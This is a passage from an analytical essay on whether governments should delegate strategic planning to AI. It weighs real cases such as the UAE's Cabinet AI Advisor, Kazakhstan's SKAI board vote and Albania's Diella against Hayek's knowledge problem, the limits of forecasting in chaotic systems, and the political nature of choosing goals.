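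The survey is good evidence of what practitioners did and thought in mid-2025, but it did not compare the quality of foresight with and without AI. The respondents came from three professional networks and had an interest in remaining necessary, although only 18 per cent of the AI users expected AI to reduce their role. *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us about the future*, the World Economic Forum's summary of the findings, says that choosing among futures "remains profoundly human", which may be right but was not tested in the survey.

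### The problem of surprise

In *Myth of the AI Oracle*, Brenner (2026), a former head of American counterintelligence policy, is more enthusiastic about AI's present abilities but more pessimistic about its prospects as a strategist. Brenner credits AI with perfect recall, excellent summaries, almost instant assessments of a situation, and the ability to work out how best to deploy limited defences against a possible attack. The last of these amounts to a recommendation, so Brenner would go as far as step four on a well-defined military problem, but would not let AI make strategic decisions alone.

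One reason is missing data. Before the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States stopped flying U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles there, because it had never done anything like that before. Brenner thinks an AI system trained on past events would tend to make the same mistake.

Another reason is that people react to plans. Governments respond to one another's moves, whereas the weather doesn't change because someone carries an umbrella. In the aquifer case, if the ministry announces that pumping limits will start in year three, farmers may pump as much as they can before then. Brenner does not expect artificial general intelligence to escape these problems, because it would have its own point of view, defend it very persuasively and could still be surprised.

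All this is a good argument against expecting AI to predict the future reliably, but a weaker one for preferring human planners. A supporter of delegation could use the same examples to show how badly people handle surprise. The CIA analysts were human, as were the Israeli intelligence chief who felt certain in 1973 that Egypt would not cross the Suez Canal and the American officers who refused in 1941 to run a war game about an attack on Pearl Harbor because it seemed too improbable. Brenner also argues that the more consequential a decision is, the less people will want machines alone to make it. This is a claim about what people want, and it could be true even if machines made better decisions.

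### What governments have handed over

AI can take on government planning in six steps of increasing delegation: (1) summarising evidence, (2) forecasting, (3) drafting options, (4) recommending one, (5) deciding unless a person objects, and (6) deciding and executing. Governments now have systems at most of these steps, at least on paper.

| Country | System | Task | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Agentic AI programme | Run half of government operations and services | Up to 6, mostly for services |
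| United Arab Emirates | Cabinet AI Advisor | Recommend a decision on each subject before the Cabinet | 4 |
| United Arab Emirates | System for issuing Cabinet decisions | Help to issue decisions quickly | Unclear |
| Abu Dhabi (an emirate of the UAE) | AI Committee System | Analyse and summarise proposals | 1, with some analysis of options |
| Kazakhstan | Economic forecasting | Forecast social and economic development | 2, not yet designed in April 2026 |
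| Kazakhstan | SKAI | Vote on the board of the state fund | Between 4 and 5 |
| Albania | Diella | Award public contracts | 6 as first announced, for individual cases |
| United Kingdom | Redbox | Help with ministers' paperwork | 1 |

#### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE has made the most ambitious promise. On 23 April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that half of government sectors and services would move to agentic AI within two years "for autonomous execution and decision-making" (WAM, the state news agency, 2026). The government would also assess ministers and senior officials on how quickly they adopted it.

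The first agents, which the UAE government introduced in May, did more ordinary work in tax audits, procurement, customer service and technical support, according to The National's *UAE unveils AI and data authority to create 'faster and smarter' government* (2026). On 9 September WAM (2026) described a first phase of training staff, surveying services and setting priorities. Auditing tax returns does not involve setting long-term tax policy, so the government could reach its target without delegating much planning.

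The Cabinet AI Advisor is much closer to planning. The UAE Cabinet launched it on 2 September with 32 specialised AI assistants. They assess the financial, economic, social and environmental effects of each proposal, compare it with practice abroad and with national priorities, and make recommendations using an approved set of sources (WAM, *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, 2026). The system also connects new subjects to past Cabinet decisions and gives a final recommendation on each new subject (The National, *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE*, 2026). Whoever writes the national priorities and approves the sources therefore has a good deal of influence over the advice.

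The Cabinet also receives recommendations from a human adviser, the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, which reviews policies and strategies from federal bodies (WAM, *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*, 2026). This could give the Cabinet a useful second opinion, but the two opinions may not be independent because the new AI system also serves the council.

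At the same September meeting, the Cabinet approved a separate system for issuing its decisions, with support from agentic AI and the Cabinet AI Advisor. WAM described its purpose as continuity of work and swift decision-making "within a governed framework". WAM did not specify whether ministers must approve each decision or can only object. The UAE has reached step five if decisions are issued unless somebody objects, but if ministers must approve each one, the software may be used for little more than paperwork.

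In WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026), Emirati participants in a national AI programme echoed the adviser-only view, saying that the Cabinet AI Advisor would support ministers without replacing their judgement or accountability. One of them, Sultan AlRaeesi, called for clear rules on transparency, validation and accountability. Another, Mohammed Alketbi, expected AI agents to later break objectives into tasks, monitor the results and identify when the government should act again, which would extend AI's role from writing the plan to following it up.

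Abu Dhabi's government has come closest to using AI in adopting a strategic plan. In September its Executive Council used the AI Committee System for the first time, to analyse proposals, write summaries and provide insights during the discussion. Officials could trace its outputs to the source documents, the kind of check Fourie and colleagues recommend. At that meeting the council approved a second five-year phase of the emirate's Liveability Strategy, according to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026). The newspaper did not report what, if anything, the system contributed to that decision.

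#### Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan's prime minister, Olzhas Bektenov, made a mild version of the overload argument on 28 April 2026. He told the economy and AI ministries to propose a way to use AI in economic forecasting, saying that AI can process large volumes of data, find patterns and make more accurate forecasts, the news agency Trend reported. Officials had not yet designed the system, so the claimed gain in accuracy was untested.

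The country's state fund, Samruk-Kazyna, went further in October 2025, when it gave an AI system called SKAI a vote on its board of directors. The fund controls many of Kazakhstan's largest oil, gas, uranium, transport and power companies. BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026) confirmed in January that SKAI had taken part in six meetings with three to seven items each, or 18 to 42 in all. SKAI writes an opinion on each item and votes accordingly. The fund's head of digitalisation, Ablaikhan Ospanov, said it had voted in favour of practically everything, as had the other directors.

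SKAI's vote is hard to place on the ladder. Unlike a recommendation, it counts even if nobody agrees with it, but it changes the result only when the other directors are almost evenly split. By Ospanov's account, they rarely were. The seat may also be unlawful. According to TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*, Kazakhstan's financial regulator told an association of minority shareholders that only a natural person can be a board member.

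The fund had said that SKAI would reduce the human factor and make its management more transparent. In January 2026 its chief executive told the government that AI would take part in 70 per cent of management decisions within two years (Kazakhstan Today, 2026). In November the authorities detained him on suspicion of a corruption-related offence, and on 1 December President Tokayev called the fund "a symbol of economic inefficiency" and ordered reform proposals within a month. *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* (Smolina, 2026) describes the overhaul. These events make the fund's earlier promises about AI harder to rely on, but they do not show that SKAI gave bad advice, since an AI director can only examine what people put on the agenda.

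#### Albania and the United Kingdom

Albania's AI "minister" is more famous than any of these systems but has less to do with planning. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama said that Diella, an AI avatar, would manage and award all public tenders. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* noted that the government gave no details of human oversight. According to MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*, however, the government would not delegate procurement exclusively to Diella. Even in the role Rama first described, Diella would handle individual tenders, such as a contract to build a road, after somebody had decided that the country needed the road.

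Diella is still in place after its first year. In March 2026 a court in Tirana refused to order its immediate suspension but allowed a lawsuit over its appearance to continue. The actress whose face and voice it uses says she agreed to a virtual assistant on a government website, but never to a minister, according to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026). Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that Rama was still promoting Diella at the United Nations in September, now as a way to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable.

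British officials have delegated far less. Pérez-Ortiz mentions that by 2024 they had used an AI tool called Redbox to streamline ministers' work. He also cites a finding that 37 per cent of British government departments were using AI and another 25 per cent were piloting it. These figures cover AI of every kind, so they are weak evidence about planning.

### Targets and tests

Official accounts of these systems include many targets and counts of activity, but little about whether planning has improved. The UAE has announced how many assistants its Cabinet has and how many employees it will train, and Kazakhstan has counted SKAI's meetings, but these figures could be the same even if the systems' advice were useless.

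The UAE's strategy for agentic AI, which the Cabinet approved on 25 November 2026, sets targets for planning itself. It aims to at least halve the time needed to carry out government operations and develop strategies, and to improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90 per cent, WAM (2026) reported. It also calls for models "supported by" agentic AI across half of government operations, services and procedures, a softer phrase than April's "autonomous execution".

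The time target is easy to measure but could harm public consultation. Suppose the water ministry needs twelve months for a plan, with five for analysis and drafting and seven for consultation and review. Even if an AI system did all the analysis and drafting in an afternoon, the process would still take seven months. To halve the total, the ministry would have to cut a month from consultation and review, when farmers and city residents can comment on the plan.

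The quality target has the opposite problem, because its meaning is unclear. If 5 per cent of the figures in government reports are wrong, a 90 per cent reduction in errors would leave 0.5 per cent wrong. A ten-year plan has no such error count, and WAM's report gives no baseline for one. For a more useful test, the ministry could have its officials and an AI system write separate plans for the same region. Outside hydrologists could then compare the plans without knowing who wrote which, and check the forecasts each spring.

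### An adviser that is always followed

Supporters of delegation have a strong reply to the adviser-only view. If a minister accepts every recommendation, the country gets the same policies it would have got from an AI decision-maker, only later. If the minister sometimes refuses, refusing helps only if the minister can tell bad advice from good.

Suppose the adviser makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are sound. A minister who rejects ten at random will, on average, stop one bad plan and nine good ones. If rejecting a plan means doing the opposite, the minister must be right in more than half of the rejections to do better than approving everything. That becomes harder as the adviser improves, because there are fewer bad plans to find, and an overloaded minister may not manage it.

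This arithmetic works only if each recommendation is either sound or unsound, but many disagreements about a water plan come from different priorities. The adviser may rank the buy-out of pumping rights first because it gives little weight to the survival of farm towns. A minister who gives them more weight can reject the buy-out without either being mistaken. The delegation side's reply is therefore much stronger for forecasts and cost estimates than for the final choice.

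When an AI adviser and officials agree, it is also hard to tell who is following whom. SKAI and the human directors of Samruk-Kazyna agreed on nearly everything. SKAI may have reached the obvious conclusions, the directors may have deferred to it, or the items may have been so routine that anyone would have approved them. A government could find out more by asking ministers to write down their preferred option before they see the advice, then counting how often they change their minds. Experiments on whether people follow automated advice uncritically use a similar comparison.

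The adviser-only view works best if, as Fourie and colleagues require, the ministry can still do the work without the model. Without staff who can write another plan, a minister who rejects the AI's plan has none, and so will probably sign it. The condition is demanding because the government must pay people to practise work that software does faster, and a finance ministry looking for savings will consider cutting those jobs early.

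Incentives can also weaken the limits on an AI adviser. The UAE assesses its ministers partly on how fast they adopt agentic AI, so a minister who keeps overruling the Cabinet's new system may worry about looking slow. The system is meant to work 24 hours a day. If it produces recommendations faster than ministers can read them, they will have to approve some unread or delay them, and delays would conflict with the government's promise of faster decisions.

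## The objection that no planner can know enough

Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that a government could not gather the knowledge a good plan needs. Supporters of delegation and people who want AI only as an adviser both assume that it could. Hayek was answering economists who believed that a planning board with enough information could run a whole economy, and his argument did not depend on how fast the board could think.

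### Knowledge of time and place

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, granted that a single mind with all the relevant facts could find the best use of a country's resources by logic alone. But each person holds only a few of those facts, often incomplete and at odds with what other people believe. Economists call this the knowledge problem. The knowledge a central planner needs is dispersed, local and partly unspoken, so nobody can gather it in one place.

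Hayek accepted that a panel of experts might have most scientific knowledge, which he defined as knowledge of general rules. He was more concerned with "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which cargo ships are about to sail half empty. In the water ministry's country, hydrologists know how fast water moves through the aquifer, but a farmer knows that the lower corner of one field stays wet until May, that the neighbour's pump is about to fail and that her son doesn't want the farm. The ministry has no record of these facts, which all affect how much water the farm will need in year six.

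Hayek thought the ministry could not gather this sort of knowledge with a questionnaire, because statistics could not convey it. Compiling a statistic means lumping together things that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be what matters. A table showing 40,000 hectares of cotton leaves out the wet corner. Answers to a questionnaire also go out of date, and in Hayek's view economic problems arise only because things change. People can't put some of what they know into words. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning* gives the example of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong with a borrower but could not list the cues.

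Hayek therefore wanted to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot", who would learn from prices what he needed to know about the rest of the economy. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing why. But prices help only with things people pay for. If pumping is free, the farmers get no warning from prices that they are draining the aquifer.

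Hayek objected to a single plan for the whole economy. He regarded all economic activity as planning of some kind, and he thought the dispute was over who should do it. A ministry can decide whether to build a reservoir without doing what he objected to, but it would come much closer to that if it fixed every farm's crops and water for the next ten years.

### Complex phenomena

In a 1964 essay, Hayek made a stronger claim about complex phenomena, in which many parts influence one another. The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously* quotes him as calling it an "actual impossibility" to understand why events in such a system unfolded as they did, or to predict what will happen next. Hayek did think that people could predict general patterns.

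*Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a paper on Hayek's method, points out that an explanation can be incomplete because data are missing or because the theory leaves too much open. In the second case, even someone with all the data could not work out a full explanation. A theory of groundwater, for example, may not cover whether farmers who see a neighbour drilling will drill too.

In his 1974 Nobel lecture, Hayek said that the data people can measure in economics are necessarily limited. He thought economists had accepted a false theory of unemployment partly because they could find good numbers for it. An AI system that learns from government statistics could make the same mistake by giving most weight to whatever officials happened to count.

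### Sunstein and the family-outcomes contest

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein applies Hayek's argument to AI in *The AI Calculation Debate* (2024). He says that no AI system could have predicted in 2006 that Barack Obama would win the presidency two years later, or in 2005 that Taylor Swift would become a worldwide sensation. He attributes this to a lack of adequate data, since too many factors contribute to such outcomes and people influence one another. He concludes that the debate about AI is, in important respects, the same as the old debate about socialist planning.

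Sunstein's claim is narrower than these examples may suggest. According to The Regulatory Review, he accepts that AI can sometimes forecast better than people, and that with rich enough data it might give an accurate range of probabilities even for a complex system. Such a range would be very useful to a planner. The ministry needs to know roughly how likely the next government is to cancel the reservoir, even if it can't know who the next prime minister will be.

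One of Sunstein's main pieces of evidence is a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, describe how they ran it. They used a long-running study of children born in large American cities around the year 2000. Researchers had visited the families at the birth and when the child was 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15, but had not yet released the results from age 15. The organisers gave 160 teams 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, covering birth to age 9. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15:

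- the child's school grades
- the child's "grit", or perseverance
- whether the family had been evicted
- how much material hardship the household suffered
- whether the main carer had been laid off
- whether the main carer had taken part in job training

The teams also received the age-15 outcomes for half the families, which made the task easier than a true forecast. The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes they had kept secret. A score of 1 meant perfect accuracy, and 0 meant no better than predicting the average outcome for every family.

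The best scores were about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives more exact scores of 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for layoffs. Because the scores use squared errors, a score of 0.2 means that the typical error was only about 11 per cent smaller than from guessing the average every time. The winning models were only slightly better than a model with four variables: the mother's ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome itself.

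The teams used many different methods, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. They tended to fail on the same families, usually those with unusual outcomes, such as eviction. This suggests that the data were the main constraint, as Sunstein argues, because a better method should have helped at least one team.

The contest took place in 2017 and covered only six outcomes, but Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict*, tried to predict 484 outcomes from the same study, using up to 15,160 models for each. They could not predict most of the outcomes well. Even for the most predictable ones, their elaborate procedure usually did little better than a very simple one. However, they used standard machine-learning methods on about 2,100 families, so a system that learned from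 millions of tax and health records might do better.

Individual lives may stay this hard to predict, but planners mostly work with totals. If 100,000 households each have an independent 10 per cent chance of eviction, nobody can tell which will lose their homes, but the total will almost certainly be between 9,700 and 10,300. A housing ministry can use that range to plan shelters. The estimate fails if something such as a recession raises the risk for every household at once.

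Hayek also noticed that totals are steadier than the details, but he attributed this to people constantly adjusting, as when one supplier steps in after another fails to deliver. If he was right, a planner who fixes everyone's share of a steady total may prevent the adjustments that keep it steady.

### Why computing power does not buy foresight

If the problem is missing data, more sensors and faster computers might seem to be the answer. In some systems they help very little. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability of Complex Systems*, explain that in a chaotic system tiny errors build up over time, so short forecasts can work while long ones fail. The logistic map, a standard textbook example, shows how quickly this can happen. It is a rule for getting each value from the one before:

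next x = r × x × (1 − x)

Here x is a number between 0 and 1, such as an insect population as a fraction of its maximum, and r sets how fast the population grows. At r = 4 the map is chaotic, and a small error roughly doubles at each step. The table follows three starting values that differ by a millionth or less.

| Step | Start at 0.3 | Start at 0.300001 | Start at 0.300000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
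| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 | 0.0434 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.177 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 | 0.941 |

Twenty doublings multiply an error by about a million, so an error of one in a million makes the forecast useless after about 20 steps. Measuring the starting value 1,000 times more accurately, as in the last column, extends the forecast by only about ten steps, because ten doublings multiply an error by about 1,000. Another ten steps would require another thousandfold improvement. A faster computer doesn't help, because the rule is simple enough to work out by hand and the error comes from the starting value.

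Some nonlinear processes are easier to predict. At r = 2.5 the same rule settles at 0.6 from any starting value between 0 and 1, and once x is close to 0.6 an error roughly halves at each step. Even at r = 4, long-run frequencies are easy to predict. From almost any starting value, x is below 0.1 about 20 per cent of the time over a long run. If x were the level of a reservoir, a forecaster could say how often it would run low but not in which years. To meet its goal of rationing water in at most one summer in ten, the water ministry mainly needs to know how often the reservoir will run low.

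### Which policy quantities are predictable

Weather is the clearest real case of chaos. No computer can predict whether it will rain in the capital on a particular day in year seven, or how high the river will be. Whether or not they are mathematically chaotic, crop prices, election results and the dates of financial crises are also very hard to forecast years ahead, because people react to one another and to the forecasts.

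Many of the numbers in a strategic plan are much easier to predict. Nearly everyone who will turn 18 in the country in ten years' time is an eight-year-old already living there. Engineers can estimate how fast water mains wear out. Errors in the aquifer forecast mostly add up instead of doubling. If the ministry underestimates the yearly decline by 5 centimetres, its forecast will be half a metre out after ten years. A 5-centimetre error that doubled every year would grow to about 51 metres in the same time.

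Thresholds make some of these forecasts less useful. If the water table is falling by 90 centimetres a year, an error of half a metre shifts the predicted start of well failures by about seven months. Later events are harder to predict, because the first failures might set off a rush to drill deeper.

Xu and colleagues recommend estimating how far ahead anyone could forecast before spending money on better methods. In their example, farmers need forecasts that are right 80 per cent of the time, and weather forecasts are that accurate only up to ten days ahead, so spending heavily on monthly forecasts would be a waste. A ministry considering an AI planner could make the same estimate for each number in its plan. Better software could improve the groundwater forecast a good deal, but it would do little to improve the forecast of cotton prices in year eight.

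### No science of what to optimise

Even a planner with perfect forecasts would have to know what to aim for. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) lists ten limits of the AI systems that governments use to run societies. The most important is that there is no established science for choosing which goal function to optimise. A goal function turns everything about an outcome into a single score, so that a computer can search for the plan with the best score.

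Suppose the ministry has two plans. Plan A avoids rationing but eliminates 3,000 farm jobs. Plan B eliminates only 500 jobs but requires rationing in two summers. If the ministry treats one summer of rationing as equal to 1,000 lost jobs, Plan B is better, because its total harm equals 2,500 lost jobs, compared with 3,000 for Plan A. If it treats a summer of rationing as equal to 2,000 lost jobs, Plan B's total rises to 4,500 and Plan A is better. An AI system can work out that the ranking flips at 1,250 jobs, which would be very useful for ministers to know. But it cannot determine from any amount of data on rainfall or employment whether the right number is above or below 1,250. Neither can human economists, and who should choose the number is a political question.

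Pournaras and colleagues also doubt that governments should optimise a single score at all. They say approaches with several goals can sometimes do "better than optimal", which makes sense if the score left out something people care about. They warn that data-driven government tends to neglect what it can't quantify, such as trust, friendship and solidarity. The water ministry can count jobs and cubic metres, but it would struggle to measure what a farm town loses when half the families leave.

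Pournaras and colleagues also reply to the hope that more data will solve the knowledge problem. They say that people now produce data faster than computers can process them, computers process data faster than networks can transmit them, and the world's interconnectedness is growing faster than any of these. A government could therefore collect more data every year and still understand a smaller share of what is going on. They list these limits briefly in the introduction to a handbook, with little argument for each, so the list is more useful as a checklist than as evidence.

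### The reply: AI can move local knowledge

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig (2025) reply to Hayek, arguing that powerful AI weakens both of the usual reasons for leaving decisions to people on the spot. First, it makes local knowledge transferable, because sensors, transcripts and sales records can capture much of what only a shopkeeper used to know. With detailed sales data, a distant head office may now know more than the shopkeeper about a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream. Second, AI lets the centre process far more of this information than any group of managers could.

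Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés. Each manager decides how much effort to put into things that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. A manager who owns her café has more reason to make the effort, because she keeps some of the benefit even if she falls out with headquarters. If headquarters owns both cafés, it can coordinate them, which may make everyone's effort worth more. The result depends on two numbers:

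- The coordination multiplier, λ, is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of only one.
- Local autonomy, α, is the share of the value of that effort that a manager could obtain with her own café and no help from headquarters. It runs from 0 to 1.

If local knowledge cannot move, the model agrees with Hayek, and the managers should own the cafés. If it can move, central ownership is certain to be better when

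λ > 1 + 3α

The condition comes from comparing a manager's rewards under each arrangement. Suppose a little extra effort is worth 1 when she works with headquarters and one café. Under the model's rule for dividing the proceeds, the part of her reward that depends on ownership is then λ/6 if headquarters owns both cafés, and 1/6 + α/2 if she owns hers. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when λ/6 is larger, which means λ > 1 + 3α.

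If a manager could obtain half the value alone, α is 0.5 and her reward as an owner is 1/6 + 1/4, or about 0.42. Coordination then has to multiply the value of her effort by more than 2.5. If it triples the value, her reward under headquarters is 0.5, and central ownership is better. If it only doubles the value, her reward is 0.33 and the condition fails. The condition is sufficient to justify central ownership but not always necessary, because headquarters also works harder when it owns the cafés, which might make central ownership better even when the condition fails.

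A similar formula applies when a headquarters can't keep track of everything. With 100 cafés and the same local autonomy, a headquarters that can handle only 20 of them needs a multiplier above about 7.6. If AI lets it handle all 100, a multiplier of about 1.5 is enough. Faster processing could therefore favour centralisation even if coordination became no more valuable.

Companies were shifting planning from local managers to computers long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. The company's co-founder said the manager's job was to execute the plan, "not to plan".

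The model is about firms, though, and a government differs from a café chain in important ways. The chain buys flour and hires staff at market prices, so headquarters can see what these things are worth elsewhere. A government that planned the whole economy would have no outside prices to consult. The two managers and headquarters also agree on what counts as success, whereas the farmers and the capital's residents do not. Nobody has measured λ or α for a water ministry. The multiplier may well be high for an aquifer, because each farmer's pumping lowers the neighbours' wells. That is a reason to coordinate pumping centrally, but not to decide centrally what each farmer should grow.

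Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that AI could also support local decision-making. If it makes the headquarters' knowledge easy to share, local managers can use that knowledge to make better decisions themselves. The ministry could send every farmer a good forecast of the water table and let them choose their crops. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect much more centralisation overall, especially where local decisions depend heavily on one another. They allow that people may keep an advantage in rare situations with little data, and that local decisions may work better in turbulent times.

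### Knowledge that nobody has yet

Cosmos Institute replies to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig that some knowledge does not exist until people act. Before Sony launched the Walkman in 1979, its market research had repeatedly found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. People came to want one partly because it existed, so Sony could not have found the demand in any data collected beforehand. The economy would also change in response to the government's plan.

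These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could plan a whole economy in detail. They are weaker reasons against planning one part of it, because a government can create some of the missing knowledge by trying things out. The ministry could buy out pumping rights in one district and see what the farmers do with the money before it starts in the others.

The institute is less convincing when it says that AI cannot acquire the kind of judgement the bank manager has. It admits that the philosopher Michael Polanyi once made a similar claim about driving, and that self-driving cars now work well. A reader commenting under the essay makes the better point that the essay judges planning by too high a standard. Even if perfect central planning is impossible, governments may still have plenty of room to plan better than they do now.

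### A simulated contest between planner and market

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) tests this objection directly in invented economies with 150 sectors and 140 firms. The computer planner receives an estimate of demand that is off by about 3 per cent, then calculates how much each sector must produce, including what the sectors use up themselves. For example, if power stations consume a fifth of the electricity they generate, they have to generate 100 units to deliver 80. In the market version, firms adjust their output over ten rounds as prices change. A separate program adds up eleven kinds of loss, including shortages, inequality, corruption and violations of rights.

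The planner's average loss was 0.10 and the market's was 0.31. A version of the market with more hedging against shortages had a loss of 0.27. The planner had the lowest loss in every simulated economy, including 100 extra ones.

Fernández Salguero acknowledges that these numbers are weak evidence about real planning, and explains why. In a typical simulated economy, 61 of the 150 sectors have no firms, and none can enter later. The program sets the planner's rights violations at zero, whatever the planner does. The planner also has a rule that pushes the supply of essential goods towards 94 per cent of demand, while the market has no similar rule. The extra simulations don't make the evidence stronger, because they all share these flaws.

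The test also gives the planner the local knowledge that Hayek said no central authority could collect, including the true production needs and capacity of every sector and hidden information about each region. Hayek had already granted that planning would be a matter of logic for someone who knew all this. The core calculation for an economy of 2,600 sectors took less than a hundredth of a second, so computation is no longer a serious obstacle to central planning, but collecting accurate data still is.

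### Ambitious plans by anyone

This objection gives little reason to prefer human planners. Officials don't know about the wet corner of the field either, and errors in a chaotic system grow just as fast when a person makes the forecast. Sunstein says that AI will struggle with such predictions "not because it is AI" but because it lacks the data. If a ministry insists on writing a detailed ten-year plan for every farm, the knowledge problem doesn't settle whether officials or an AI system should write it.

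The knowledge problem limits how much a government can gain from delegating planning to AI. Where nobody has the necessary data, the best possible planner will not do much better than an average one. The gain is likely to be largest for things like groundwater, which is measurable and changes slowly, and smallest for things like crop prices.

Part of Hayek's argument has also become weaker. He assumed that local knowledge would have to reach central planners as statistics. A language model can read ten thousand letters from farmers describing their land in their own words, and ask each farmer follow-up questions. It will still miss what farmers can't put into words, and farmers who know that their answers will decide their water quota have a reason to exaggerate. Officials who visit the farms pick up some of what the letters leave out, so a ministry that replaced its field staff with an AI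 system could know less than before.

The most sensible response is to plan fewer things centrally. The ministry could set a limit on total pumping, which depends mostly on hydrology, and let farmers trade pumping rights within it. An olive grower who would earn an extra $300 from another 1,000 cubic metres of water could buy them for $200 from a cotton grower who would earn only $120. Both would gain, and the ministry would not need to know how much either farmer could earn from the water. It would still have to set the limit because, as Fernández Salguero notes, prices do not automatically include environmental costs.

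AI could make this restraint harder to maintain. Officials working by hand would never try to write a separate ten-year schedule for every farm in the country, but an AI system could produce them all in an afternoon. These schedules would look much better informed than a single limit on pumping, even though most of their figures for year nine would be guesses.

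## The objection that planning is a political responsibility

People who see planning as a political responsibility may accept that an AI system would write a better plan than the ministry, but they deny that this gives it any right to decide. They would treat it like a hydrologist, who may understand the aquifer far better than the water minister does but can't order farmers to stop pumping. The minister has that power because voters elected a parliament and parliament granted it. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund calls it the expert/boss fallacy to infer that whoever knows best should be in charge.

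Critics of delegation argue that planning requires ranking goals that people disagree about, and that somebody has to answer for the plan if it fails. Some writers add that a state relying on AI may have less reason to care what its citizens want.

### Goals that people dispute

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) that planners could not work like engineers or scientists. They called chess problems and equations "tame" because everyone agrees on what the problem is and can tell when somebody has solved it. They called most planning problems "wicked", meaning tricky rather than evil. Nobody can state such a problem fully without already having a solution in mind. Solutions are better or worse, not true or false, and people judge them differently according to their interests and values.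 Every serious attempt also has lasting effects, so planners can't undo it and start again.

In the water ministry's country, a farmers' leader says the problem is the capital's leaking pipes, a city councillor says it is cotton growing in a dry region, and an angler says it is a river that nearly dries up every August. By defining the problem differently, each of them has already partly chosen a remedy.

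Suppose an AI system finds four plans that would all meet the ministry's two goals: rationing in at most one summer in ten and a stable aquifer by the final year.

| Plan | Farm jobs lost | Rise in the capital's water bills | Natural summer flow left in the river |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy-out of pumping rights | 3,000 | 2% | 55% |
| Desalination | 600 | 25% | 80% |
| Reservoir and mains repairs | 200 | 10% | 30% |
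| Larger reservoir, no repairs | 400 | 12% | 25% |

The system can rule out the larger reservoir because the smaller one with repairs does better on all three counts. The farmers' leader, the councillor and the angler should all agree to that. But of the three remaining options, the buy-out is best for the capital's households, desalination is best for the river, and the smaller reservoir is best for the farms. More data would not settle whose interests should come first, just as it would not settle how to weigh farm jobs against summers of rationing.

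Military planners have faced the same difficulty. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not*, describes how the staff of U.S. Forces Japan used language models to plan a campaign. The headquarters has to keep troops ready, manage an alliance, carry out policy and conduct diplomacy, and it answers to different authorities for different jobs. The models repeatedly produced tidy accounts of the command's purpose, but each account failed somewhere, usually because it subordinated one role to another. The planners eventually advised the commander to stop looking for a single account and to accept three roles, each with its own priorities.

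Denzel, a Marine Corps planner, found the models useful because new accounts took almost no effort to produce, so the staff could compare several and see where each one failed. He is more worried about plans that give every objective similar weight and look finished although nobody has decided what to sacrifice. He has seen staffs treat such a plan as a substitute for a decision. In his view, priority is "not discovered in the data, but asserted by an authority".

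This is one planner's experience at one headquarters, and he says himself that staffs were tempted to write evenly balanced plans long before AI. He also goes too far when he says that AI cannot rank what should prevail, since a language model asked to choose among the water plans will produce a ranking with reasons. But the farmers would have no obligation to accept that ranking, which is enough for his argument.

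Policy researchers disagree about how much of policymaking is technical. Fourie (2025), in *Deciding How to Respond*, contrasts two traditions. The technical one goes back to the political scientist Harold Lasswell, who in 1956 divided decision-making into seven functions, from gathering intelligence to ending a policy. In the deliberative tradition, people work out through argument what the problem is and what would count as success. Fourie thinks the technical approach suits clearly defined problems, and the deliberative one suits problems that are ambiguous or contested, or whose results take years to appear. A ten-year water plan involves many problems of both kinds.

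Fourie's procedure is meant for deciding how to respond to AI systems, but a water ministry could use it too. Officials and representatives of the people affected would first agree on who takes part and on a rule for ending the debate. A wider group would then debate the options while somebody keeps a log of the arguments. Finally, the decision-makers would apply the agreed rule and publish their reasons along with any dissent. An AI system could keep the log and explain the hydrology to laypeople. But choosing the participants and the rule is a use of power, so a ministry that left those choices to software would be delegating power as well as clerical work. The procedure also takes time, and overloaded officials have little of it.

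### Who answers for a bad plan

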